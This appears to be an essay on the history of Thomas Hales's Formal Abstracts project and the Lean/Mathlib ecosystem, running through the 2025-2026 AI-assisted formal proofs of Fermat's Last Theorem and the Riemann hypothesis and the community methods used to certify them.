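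Buzzard (2018) passed on news of the funding in March in *FABSTRACTS funded*, and Lean users discussed the target for how often people would use the service. Andrew Ashworth found it ambitious. Gabriel Ebner calculated that it meant about five uses a day, which he thought would be easy to reach if every visit to the website counted. Buzzard expected some of the money to pay for the definitions that mathematicians would need.

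In 2019 Hales listed four members of the Pittsburgh group: van Doorn, Jesse Han, Koundinya Vajjha and Luis Berlioz, who was using machine learning to extract definitions from papers. They worked with Jeremy Avigad at Carnegie Mellon and Tran Nam Trung in Hanoi.

Their most substantial formal abstract was for the classification of finite simple groups. A simple group is one that cannot be broken down into smaller groups, rather as a prime number cannot be factored. Mathematicians worked on the classification for more than a century, and announced its completion in 2004. van Doorn (2019), in *A Formal Abstract of the Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, describes the Lean version, on which he worked with Hales, Han and Vajjha. It states that every finite simple group belongs to one of four families:

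| Family | What the definition requires |
|---|---|
| Cyclic groups of prime order | addition modulo a prime number |
| Alternating groups | the even permutations of five or more objects |
| Groups of Lie type | 14 pieces of data, mostly from algebraic geometry, which the team called a "Lie theater" |
| Sporadic groups | separate constructions for 26 exceptional groups |

The team defined five of the sporadic groups using Steiner systems. A Steiner system is a set of points with certain subsets, called blocks, chosen so that every selection of a fixed number of points lies in exactly one block. For example, seven points can have seven blocks of three such that any two points lie together in exactly one block. Another seven groups come from the Leech lattice, a regular arrangement of points in 24 dimensions. Eight come from the Monster, the largest sporadic group. The team defined most of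 the remaining six by listing generators and the equations they satisfy.

For each missing proof, the team wrote "omitted", the name of an axiom that makes every proposition true. Lean would also accept 0 = 1 with this axiom, so when it accepts the file, it confirms that the statements are well formed but not that they are true.

This is risky when a definition depends on a theorem. The Leech lattice is the only lattice in 24 dimensions that meets three conditions. It is unimodular, which among other things means that it has one point per unit of volume. It is even, so the squared length of every vector is an even number. It also has no vector of squared length 2, so every nonzero vector has squared length at least 4. In Lean, the team stated that such a lattice exists, omitted the proof, and used that statement to define Λ_24 as one such lattice.

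If somebody had typed 6 instead of 4, no lattice would have met the conditions, but Lean would still have accepted the definition. If somebody had left out the condition about squared length 2, 24 different lattices would have qualified. Nothing would have determined which one Lean picked, so the seven groups built from the Leech lattice would have had no definite meaning. Van Doorn warned about specifying too little or too much in this way.

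Still, the experiment went well. The team produced the statement less than ten months after the "vaporware" talk. Van Doorn found that building a library this way took much less time than full formalization, because the team could also skip many trivial lemmas and did not have to look for the most convenient of several equivalent definitions. He concluded that large libraries of research mathematics seemed feasible, although adding proofs later would require refining the definitions and rewriting some statements.

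### Wiedijk's objection

Freek Wiedijk, a specialist in formal proof at Radboud University, had described the danger in January 2018 on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics. In a discussion of Fermat's Last Theorem, another subscriber had proposed adding well-known results as axioms without proving them. *What is the current state of the research about proving FLT?* (Smith, 2018) quotes Wiedijk's reply that, in his experience, it was "very hard to get statements like this fully correct" without formalizing the full proof of everything. He wrote that a formalization yields basically one bit of information, "yes, this is correct", and that unproved statements taint that bit.

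Wiedijk then added that "on the other hand" Hales's project was quite close to this proposal. He didn't say whether he thought Hales was making the same mistake, but the phrase suggests that he saw the project as some reason to take the idea seriously. Robert Solovay, a well-known logician, replied asking for a link to the project.

The objection applies less directly to Formal Abstracts than to the proposal about Fermat. A proof built on a false axiom can't be trusted, but a faulty theorem in a catalogue mainly affects its own entry. A faulty definition does more damage because it affects every later entry that uses the defined term. Van Doorn pointed out that one definition in the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture had needed nearly 40 revisions. He ended his slide on such problems with "Solution: Do Formal Abstracts anyway".

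In June 2020, Lean users discussed Formal Abstracts and whether Mathlib should accept definitions without theorems. Rob Lewis asked how anyone could know that a definition was right without having proved something about it. Buzzard replied that whoever proved the first lemmas would discover any mistake, which he could then fix. He had worked this way on perfectoid spaces, where the team began with gaps in both definitions and theorems and gradually filled them all. He also described a student who had nearly given up because he could not get a basic definition in ring theory to work, but who was happily proving theorems once he had it.

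Barton took a middle position. He thought unproved theorem statements worked better than untested definitions, but that people could get simple definitions right the first time. Lewis eventually persuaded Buzzard to keep his definitions outside Mathlib.

Buzzard's answer is convincing for a library whose users prove things with it. But Formal Abstracts deliberately left out proofs, so it would have had to rely on referees or on other people using its definitions to find the mistakes.

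### Controlled English

Lean also fell short of the first requirement, that people be able to read the statements. In the file on finite simple groups, the map that sends two elements h and k to hkh⁻¹ takes several lines of composed functions. The team explained such definitions in comments, but van Doorn admitted this was not a great way to learn the material.

In Edinburgh in May 2019, Hales proposed a controlled natural language for Lean. This is a restricted form of English with fixed rules that a computer can parse and an ordinary reader can follow. Several such languages for mathematics already existed, but most translated into first-order logic, which is simpler than Lean's logic. Hales had studied one called Naproche-SAD and concluded that "very little linguistics is required to achieve passable English". Much of the resemblance to English comes from stock phrases, synonyms and filler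 words.

Koepke (2019), in *A ForTheL-like CNL for Lean*, rewrote Hales's sample text in an existing controlled language within two weeks. One definition begins "A divisor of n is a number m such that" and continues with the equation n = m · a "for some number a". A program parses "such that" as the start of a condition and "for some" as a claim of existence, so it can produce the formal condition ∃ a, n = m · a. A reader who has never seen a proof assistant can understand the English, and the program can parse it in only one way.

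Within the project, Han wrote a parser for Colada, a language meant for the kind of logic that Lean uses. Han described it in *colada-parser* as "still experimental and under heavy development". Writing the parser was harder than writing more formal abstracts in Lean, and it came before the project had opened its service to anyone. Cerna, De Lon and colleagues still listed open challenges six years later in *Integration of controlled natural language in formal mathematics systems* (2025).

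### The standstill

In June 2020 Formal Abstracts was not accepting contributions. In February 2021 Huỳnh (2021), in *is formal abstracts maintained*, remarked that the project seemed inactive but that people often mentioned it. Buzzard understood that Hales had been thinking hard about controlled natural language because he wanted to use it for the database. Hales was giving a talk on the subject at Harvard that day, so he had not lost interest. No one seems to have announced that the project was over. Its website still describes a "design phase" and says that the team is not actively seeking contributions.

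The project achieved little of what it had promised under the grant. The foundation had described a project involving thousands of papers, but the best-known result was a single theorem, though one that was exceptionally hard to state. The team wrote experimental software but never opened the public search service or the submissions page. One large example and some experiments were also far too little to train a machine-learning system on published mathematics.

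In these years Han and van Doorn, who were on the team, also formally proved that the usual axioms of set theory cannot settle the continuum hypothesis, a question about the sizes of infinite sets. This was a serious achievement, but it was a full formal proof, which Hales had thought unreasonable to ask for across all of mathematics.

The work on the finite simple groups suggests that the idea was workable, at least for a small expert team and one theorem at a time. To cover thousands of papers, the team would also have needed a large stock of shared definitions, and the change of language probably delayed outside help in writing them. By 2021, as Buzzard told Huỳnh, other Lean users were working hard to add to Mathlib the definitions needed to state modern theorems.

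## What came of the 2017 agenda by 2026

The Formal Abstracts service never opened, but Hales's talk "Big Conjectures" led Kevin Buzzard, who was in the audience, to take up Lean. Buzzard's students and colleagues then wrote many of the definitions that Formal Abstracts had lacked.

### Buzzard's turn to Lean

Buzzard (2019) recalls in *The future of mathematics?*, the slides of a talk at Microsoft, that he had grown nervous about the state of the mathematical literature. In June 2017 he came across an online question about the formal proof of the odd order theorem and spent two weeks trying out the proof assistant Coq. Then he saw Hales's talk and realised that formalizing all of mathematics might be possible in theory.

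After the talk, somebody asked Hales which system he would use, and he said Lean. Buzzard had never heard of it. In the Quanta Magazine podcast *Can Computers Be Mathematicians?*, he remembers looking it up and finding that it "had hardly any mathematics in it". He liked that users write tactics, the commands that fill in routine steps, in the same language as the mathematics. Expanding (x + y)² from the axioms takes about 20 lines, and a tactic reduces this to one.

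That autumn Buzzard started a student club and a blog, both called Xena. Most of the students soon left because nobody, including Buzzard, knew what they were doing. The two who stayed were Chris Hughes and Kenny Lau, whose Langlands poster Hales showed the following summer. He and these two students defined schemes, the basic objects of modern algebraic geometry and an item on Hales's Obergurgl list. Twenty undergraduates spent the summer of 2018 formalizing their curriculum. By September 2019 twelve Imperial students had work in Mathlib, a sizeable share for one university, given that the whole library had only 132 contributors at the end of 2020.

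The 2019 definition of perfectoid spaces shows why definitions can be hard to formalize. A manifold is a topological space that looks like a ball near every point. Before Lean will accept this definition, someone has to show that a ball is a topological space, which is easy. A perfectoid space is a "locally ringed space" that looks like an "affinoid perfectoid space" near every point. This requires a proof that affinoid perfectoid spaces are locally ringed spaces, or something slightly weaker, which is a difficult theorem. Anyone writing a catalogue without proofs would have had to assume it.

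Buzzard wondered whether the project was serious research or an "elaborate PR stunt", and thought it might be both. The project brought him invitations from mathematics departments across Europe. Peter Scholze, who had invented perfectoid spaces, later asked him who would check the details of a theorem in Scholze's new work with Dustin Clausen. Volunteers proved a key part of the theorem in Lean in about five months.

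Buzzard had not forgotten what Hales had proposed. In 2019 he still wanted a database of definitions and theorem statements, but he thought that professional mathematicians would first have to put hundreds or thousands of definitions into Lean. Mathlib has since grown into the stock of definitions that such a database would need:

| | End of 2020 | End of 2021 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 15,437 | 24,861 | over 100,000 |
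| Theorems | 44,038 | 72,847 | nearly 300,000 |
| Lines of code | 455,152 | 745,259 | 2.5 million |
| Contributors | 132 | 209 | over 700 |

The earlier figures come from the Lean community's year-end review, *2021*. The latest come from Hales's essay *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), on Terence Tao's blog.

### What was already under way

According to Hales, Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started Mathlib in 2017 with material from Lean's core library. Leonardo de Moura had introduced Lean in 2013, and Hales first attended Jeremy Avigad's seminar on it in 2015. A small group in Pittsburgh was already using Lean when Hales told Buzzard about it.

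Microsoft asked Buzzard why he was pushing the library when Lean 3 was only an experiment, and he replied that he couldn't stop because it was too much fun. According to Buzzard, the mathematicians' problems with Lean 3 led de Moura to rewrite the program. As Hales had warned in 2018, Lean 4 could not read the old library, so the community had to translate about 750,000 lines.

Lawrence Paulson's ALEXANDRIA project also owed little to Hales's talk. Paulson had applied for its European grant in 2016, and the project ran in Cambridge from 2017 to 2023. His group used Isabelle and defined schemes in it too, without the dependent types that many people thought such mathematics required. This answered part of the 2017 agenda's question about "pragmatic foundations", though most mathematicians who took up formalization still chose Lean.

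The talk also reached others. *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023) lists it first among talks in which mathematicians explain why formalization matters to them. But Buzzard is the only person known to have changed course because of it.

### Autoformalization

In the summer of 2025, the Isaac Newton Institute held a second Big Proof programme on formalizing mathematics at scale. Since the first programme, Lean users had built a large shared library, and AI systems had begun to write formal proofs. Hales dates the growing confidence in autoformalization to the spring and summer of 2025.

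In September 2025 the company Math Inc. formalized the prime number theorem with AI, although people had to step in whenever the system got stuck. In January 2026 Josef Urban reported that 130,000 lines of formal topology, covering much of a standard textbook, had been produced in two weeks. In March Math Inc. formalized the theorem on sphere packing in 24 dimensions in about 500,000 lines, later cut to 200,000. Flyspeck had taken about as many lines and 20 work-years.

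Fermat's Last Theorem was formalized much faster than people had expected. In 2019 Buzzard thought that with $100 million he could get a team to formalize the proof in ten years. In the podcast he spoke of hundreds of person-years. He began the work in 2024 with a five-year grant of £1 million, promising only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reported that Claude had written a complete Lean proof in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

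Buzzard explained in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that this proof follows a 1995 account of the original argument and covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards. An earlier Lean proof had dealt with the odd "regular" primes, which include every odd prime below 37, so the two proofs together cover all odd prime exponents. He compiled the code on a 96-core machine, where it took nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib.

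Buzzard congratulated Anthropic and carried on with his own project. He learned almost nothing mathematically from the result, because he had already been 99.9 per cent sure of the theorem. He had also promised his funders new definitions for Mathlib and a document that would let people explore the modern proof, and he did not expect Anthropic to supply either.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that a formal proof of a theorem nobody doubts is worth little unless people use it. Their example is the sphere-packing theorem in eight dimensions. Math Inc. completed a formal proof before the mathematicians who were already working on one. The mathematicians tried to clean up the AI-written code, found it more trouble than it was worth, and threw it away. They wrote their own version, still with plenty of AI help. Avigad, Buzzard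 and colleagues consider a bad formalization of known results worse than none, since it can discourage people from doing the work properly.

Now that proofs are easier to produce, there is also less reason to leave them out, as Hales had done. According to Buzzard, Hales's database was to contain only statements because catching up with 2,000 years of proofs was inconceivable. In September 2026 Jared Lichtman launched a project to translate "all known math into formal code".

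*The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, by the AI company Axiom, describes a library that comes close to what Hales wanted in another way. In November 2026, Axiom turned the Stacks Project, an online reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry, into some 16 million lines of Lean. Permanent tags link every formal definition and theorem to the passage it comes from. Formal Abstracts had meant to link formal and ordinary text in this way for research papers. Axiom's library covers one reference work, but it includes the proofs.

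### Statements in Formal Conjectures and elsewhere

Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures, opened in 2025, is the closest thing to a working collection of formal abstracts. It differs mainly in that most of its entries are unsolved problems for AI systems to work on, whereas a formal abstract covers the results of a published paper.

Such systems also give Google DeepMind a way of finding mistakes that Formal Abstracts did not have. As well as relying on human reviewers, it has experimented with running its own prover, AlphaProof, on the statements. If a program settles a famous problem in a few lines, the statement is probably wrong. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

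for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

Lean accepts this as a statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A prover would find this counterexample immediately. It would help much less with a statement that was wrong but about as hard as the right one.

In November 2026 someone proposed adding the Hodge conjecture to Formal Conjectures. Supplying the definitions missing from Mathlib took more than 10,000 lines of new code, and long definitions are harder to check by eye.

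Axiom also announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that Hales's team had stated in 2019 with the proofs omitted. The meaning of Axiom's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the ones for the sporadic groups. He thinks that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. His view supports Freek Wiedijk's warning that statements are hard to get right without their proofs. Axiom's work also contradicts Buzzard's 2019 prediction that advances in computers' understanding of language would not supply the definitions.

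Sometimes a paper's formal code contains a proof but does not state the main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counted about 290 theorems with such code, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Writing a formal abstract of each paper first would have made the gap obvious.

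Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the formal proof in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem does not follow the argument written in English. They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem: deciding whether a given program will ever stop, which no computer can do for all programs. Their result rules out a perfect automatic translator, but people can still check one statement at a time. If the formal statement is right, a valid formal proof establishes the theorem even when the English argument is different or faulty. Avigad and colleagues see little doubt that OpenAI's solution is correct, though they call the English proof mostly incomprehensible.

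### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released his and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. It had about 17 million lines in 175,187 Lean files, far more than anyone could read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof using four criteria that Buzzard had published eight days before the release: the statement is correct, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid.

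The first criterion was easy to meet because the statement was already in Mathlib. Experts in number theory and in Lean had vetted it there, and nobody had written it to suit Alpöge's argument.

It was less obvious that the 17 million lines proved this statement. The theorem could have had the right name but been about a different function, also called "zeta", defined somewhere in the files. To rule this out, the community wrote a separate file, called a challenge, that imports only Mathlib and contains the statement without a proof. They then compared it with Alpöge's theorem using two independent programs, one of them Comparator.

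*Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, a set of slides on de Moura's website, illustrates the method with a small challenge. The solver must supply a number called "large" and a proof that 37 < large, replacing the "sorry" that stands in for each. One solution is to use 38 and prove 37 < 38. A proof of 3 < large would not count, even though Lean would accept it, because that is not the statement in the challenge.

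Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, describes one such comparison in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The challenge contained five statements: the Riemann hypothesis and four others, including its analogue for all Dirichlet L-functions. With everything they depend on, they came to 51,692 Lean declarations, while the full proof had nearly 1.5 million. The comparison confirmed all five. Sutherland also found that the 8,322 Mathlib files used in the proof were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so nobody had changed the meaning of the statement by altering a definition it depends on.

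He then listed the axioms that the theorems depend on and found only Lean's three standard ones. Such a list would have shown the "omitted" axiom that Hales's team used in place of proofs, and it also shows any use of "sorry".

For the last criterion, several programs written in different languages checked the proof again. They worked on an exported copy, so malicious code in the original files could not affect them. The extra checks were needed because AI systems had helped people find bugs in Lean's own checker that year. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes how those bugs led him to write a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof. An older version declined Alpöge's proof because it didn't support one kind of definition the proof used, but the current version accepted the whole proof in just over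 three minutes.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that his own checks at the University of Waterloo gave the same result. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Its five statements were identical to the earlier ones, so nobody had to study them again. Rubinstein ran Comparator, which took five hours to confirm the statements and run the proof through six checkers, all of which accepted it. Writing the statements first, as Hales had recommended, saved work here, whereas the Flyspeck team had to match its Isabelle and HOL Light statements by hand.

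The classification of finite simple groups would be much harder to certify in this way, because its definitions are long and Mathlib lacks most of those for the sporadic groups. People also still have to understand the proof after it is certified. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduced the argument to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms but had not yet proved any of them outright.

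### The forecasts

At Big Proof in 2017, Timothy Gowers predicted that computers would probably surpass people at finding proofs within a few decades. By 2026, AI systems were solving problems that had defeated mathematicians for generations, so progress had gone in the direction he predicted, but faster. Christian Szegedy of Google made a closer prediction in April 2019, when he told Buzzard that computers would be beating humans at mathematics within ten years.

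In 2021 Buzzard discussed the idea of a computer proving the Riemann hypothesis "all by itself". The actual proof didn't quite happen that way. By Alpöge's account, he saw that two quite different ideas might be combined, as they could be in a simpler problem, and led Claude to the right setting. Claude then found much of what was needed and was well ahead of him by the end.

In *Lean for the working mathematician*, a guest post on Xena, Taylor (2026) describes using Lean and AI to check his own research papers and gives instructions for other mathematicians, who need only a subscription to a leading AI model. Introducing the post, Buzzard wrote that he probably would not have believed it if someone had shown it to him in 2024.

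In October 2026 Hales called autoformalization "a practical reality" and the realization of a dream that many in the field had shared for years. He wrote that he values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilization. Avigad, Buzzard and their co-authors put more weight on understanding, though Hales had also hoped, when he spoke in Cambridge in 2017, that formal statements would improve it.
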